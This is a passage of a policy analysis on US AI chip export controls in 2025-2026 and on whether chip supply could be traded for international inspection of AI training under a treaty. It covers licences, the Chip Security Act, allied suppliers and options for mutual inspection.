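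After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January 2026, the Commerce Department moved export licenses for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). The H200, which has the same peak computing speed as the H100, is below both limits, but the B30A would exceed the performance limit because its score is almost twice the H100's.

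The conditions protected American customers. Exporters had to certify that the United States had enough of the chips and that sales to China would not delay American orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The Commerce Department seems to have been in a hurry to approve the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to work faster.

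China was less eager to buy. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, although Washington had licensed more buyers. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

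Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason and announced no plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or less than 5 per cent of the supply China could get without a deal.

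The leverage formula did badly in this rough test. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and American licences allowed them to buy more than they did, but their own government held them back. An offer of H200s would therefore probably have secured little inspection in 2026. The result is weaker evidence about Nvidia's best chips, which nobody has offered China. If Beijing was holding out for those, offering them might still work.

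A Chinese negotiator would also need to judge how long any American promise would last. Within 20 months, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again, opened the way to H200 sales and then tightened the rules on chips abroad. If Beijing thought a promise of 6 million H100-equivalents had a 50% chance of being kept, it might value the offer at 3 million, and the leverage of 3.3 would fall to 1.7.

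#### Rented chips and transit countries

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also restricted Chinese companies' use of AI chips in other countries. The aim is to stop them from using remote access to get round the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant if the combined processing performance is above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Data centres that already provide that much must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also covers chips that change use after export, and American chips built into foreign machines.

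An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. The rule should make it much harder to rent enough chips for a frontier model, but a treaty as strict as MIRI's would need a lower threshold.

Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion a risk there. Shipments to American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all appear in the smuggling allegations, so the list matches the evidence reasonably well.

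Another part of the rule relies on the small number of firms in the supply chain. Chip plants and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted and meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the US government has not approved the chip's designer. Chips that TSMC sold to Sophgo ended up in Huawei's processors, which shows why checks at this stage are useful. If governments later wanted plants to report every AI chip to an inspection agency, the plants would already be asking some of the necessary questions routinely.

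The November rule increases the supplier's leverage by closing off rented computing. But a restriction is useful in a negotiation only if the buyer knows what would lift it. None of these measures offered a buyer more chips for limiting its training runs, testing its models or admitting treaty inspectors. Their terms concerned who the customer was, where the chips went and whether American buyers had enough. The United States has used its control of supply to stay ahead and to earn money, so its record in 2025 and 2026 gives no direct evidence of what China would have accepted in return for allowing inspection.

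### The bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act would come closer to trading chips for inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips exported to any foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location.

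Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits are only one of several options from which the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman also wants random inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Both criticisms seem right. The one-year delay is a maximum, so the department could act sooner.

If the department chose audits, foreign buyers would have to accept inspection to receive chips. The audits would show where the chips were, but not what anyone was computing on them. They would also cover only exported chips, not those in American data centres.

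The other main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would also add controls on chip exports. Both bills have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times, but neither had become law by 5 December 2026. Their sponsors hope to attach them to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December. His support makes new restrictions more likely, but not a bargain over AI safety.

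### Who can refuse and who can promise

Washington depends on other countries to make the chips it restricts: Taiwan for wafers and packaging, South Korea for memory, and the Netherlands for EUV machines. Japan supplies important tools and much of the light-sensitive coating used to print chip patterns.

Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that having a company's headquarters or plants in a country does not prove that the government controls them. The government also needs a law that reaches the company and the will to use it. The report divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records separately where companies have their headquarters and where they produce. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through plants on its territory.

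Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, including many chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this authority worldwide for advanced chips. Washington can therefore forbid TSMC to sell certain chips to China, as long as Taiwan tolerates this claim of authority.

Withholding chips is easier than promising them. Taiwan could halt most AI chip production by stopping packaging, and the Korean firms could do the same by stopping memory supplies, whatever the others wanted. Guaranteeing China 6 million H100-equivalents would require an American licence, Taiwanese wafers and packaging, and Korean memory, year after year, so the United States could not promise them alone. The allies would also have their own demands, since their companies would lose sales if talks failed, and Taiwan might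 hesitate to strengthen China's AI industry on any terms.

The allies could in principle use their leverage on the United States as well. American companies cannot get enough advanced chips without TSMC, so Taiwan could demand that American data centres accept inspection. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, however, which makes such a demand hard to imagine. A joint demand from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be harder to dismiss, but all four have close security ties with Washington.

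China can retaliate against chip controls by restricting rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and parts of chipmaking machines. It refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing even small amounts of rare earths, and it suspended the new rules soon after Trump and Xi met. Other countries can open their own mines and refineries, just as China built up its own chip industry in response to chip controls. But that takes years, and a threat that works for months may be enough to make Washington withdraw a control.

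A general trade cut-off would still hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI traced how chips of all kinds feed into each economy and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. That gives Beijing a reason to avoid a complete cut-off, but it doesn't give Beijing a reason to accept inspectors.

China's purchases also give it leverage, but only a little at present. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that licensed sales brought Nvidia $2.4 billion in its best recent quarter, and that the company left them out of its next forecast. China's strongest leverage is its consent, without which nobody can inspect the data centres and chip plants that other governments most want to see.

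### The largest owner is the hardest to press

According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Control of chip supply therefore puts the least pressure on the United States, which has the most compute.

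If the suppliers made every export conditional on inspection and every foreign buyer except China agreed, inspectors would reach at most the remaining 18 per cent of this compute. Some of that is in data centres abroad that belong to American companies, which Washington might exempt, as it did in the November rule. Inspection could still keep banned training from moving to these countries, but it would leave out nearly all the places where companies train the largest models.

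China has little reason to accept this arrangement. American inspectors would learn what Chinese companies were doing, while Chinese officials would have no way to check whether American companies were racing ahead. The obvious remedy is mutual inspection under the same rules, as in the MIRI draft treaty. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre, which both sides would build and guard, is one way to limit what each learns about the other.

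American critics could object that equal inspection rules would expose the United States more than China. The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China, so Chinese inspectors would see far more of the frontier than American inspectors would. They might learn how the best models work or find weaknesses in the data centres. Tests that reveal only whether a model broke the rules would reduce this risk, but the devices for running them without leaks are not ready.

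Another objection is that the United States would be giving up a race it is winning. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats cooperation between democracies as a way to pull ahead of rivals while there is a "narrow window" to do so. People who share that aim will see a common limit on training as a loss, however well inspectors can enforce it, while people who think an unrestrained race could end in disaster will see the American lead as a good position from which to negotiate. The two groups disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and better inspection cannot settle that.

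A trade may also be easier because the two governments need to know different things. Washington has only rough estimates of how many chips China makes. Beijing can estimate American purchases fairly well from published accounts and trade records, but it cannot see what the chips are used to train. As a first exchange, American inspectors could count chips at SMIC and CXMT while Chinese inspectors checked declared training runs at a few of the largest American sites. Each government would get information it could not easily get alone, though neither would get complete assurance.

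Inspectors in China would have to check nearly twice as many chips per unit of compute as the world average, because so many of China's chips are weak models. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, but a smaller share of the world's compute.

### Conditional sales, shared factory counts and an early agreement

Conditional chip sales could start soonest because the United States already requires licences for Malaysia, Thailand and the other three newly listed countries. It could add a register, short-notice visits and limits on training to the licence terms. It should add them before the buyers build their data centres, since India treated new terms for its American nuclear fuel as a breach of contract. These countries have few other sources of chips while Huawei cannot meet demand in China. But inspection that only foreigners must accept will look like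 a way to protect American companies, and buyers may drop it once China can supply them.

Pooled monitoring of factories would rely less on pressure. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and their partners would each admit inspectors from a common agency to their packaging and memory plants, and the agency would combine the counts. This monitoring could begin without any buyer's consent and would include the chips bound for American companies. Epoch AI's estimates of national shares already rely on the fact that Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. Inspectors inside the plants would get far more exact figures than customs records provide.

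Counting chips at the factory would also be the fairest first step, because it would treat American buyers like any others. If the agency published national totals, Beijing would get a reliable count of the chips going to the United States, and could be asked for its own factories' figures in return. Chip designers would object to revealing their sales, although the agency could keep company figures secret. Taiwan would probably refuse to admit officials from Beijing, so the inspectors would have to come from countries that both governments trusted. The main limitation is that a factory count doesn't show where chips end up or how their owners use them.

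A full agreement between the United States and China would need more than a count, and the leverage table offers some guidance on when to seek one. Waiting until 2028 could strengthen the American offer, but that depends on Chinese memory production growing slowly and on Washington not selling the best chips without conditions first. The rules would also take years to write. It seems wiser to begin talks now and let the offer grow during them than to wait until leverage peaks.

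A buyer could use the chips it received in exchange for inspection to break the agreement. If suppliers delivered 6 million H100-equivalents a year in quarterly instalments, a training run on a single instalment of 1.5 million could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. The buyer could take one delivery, expel the inspectors and exceed even the most lenient of the proposed limits within the month. Suppliers would therefore have to ship only to sites where monitoring was already working, and preferably to several sites that could not easily be used together to train a model.

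Chip supply also could not keep China in the agreement for long if Chinese production grew as fast as in the optimistic scenario. China's main reason to keep admitting inspectors would then be that leaving would end its own access to American data centres.
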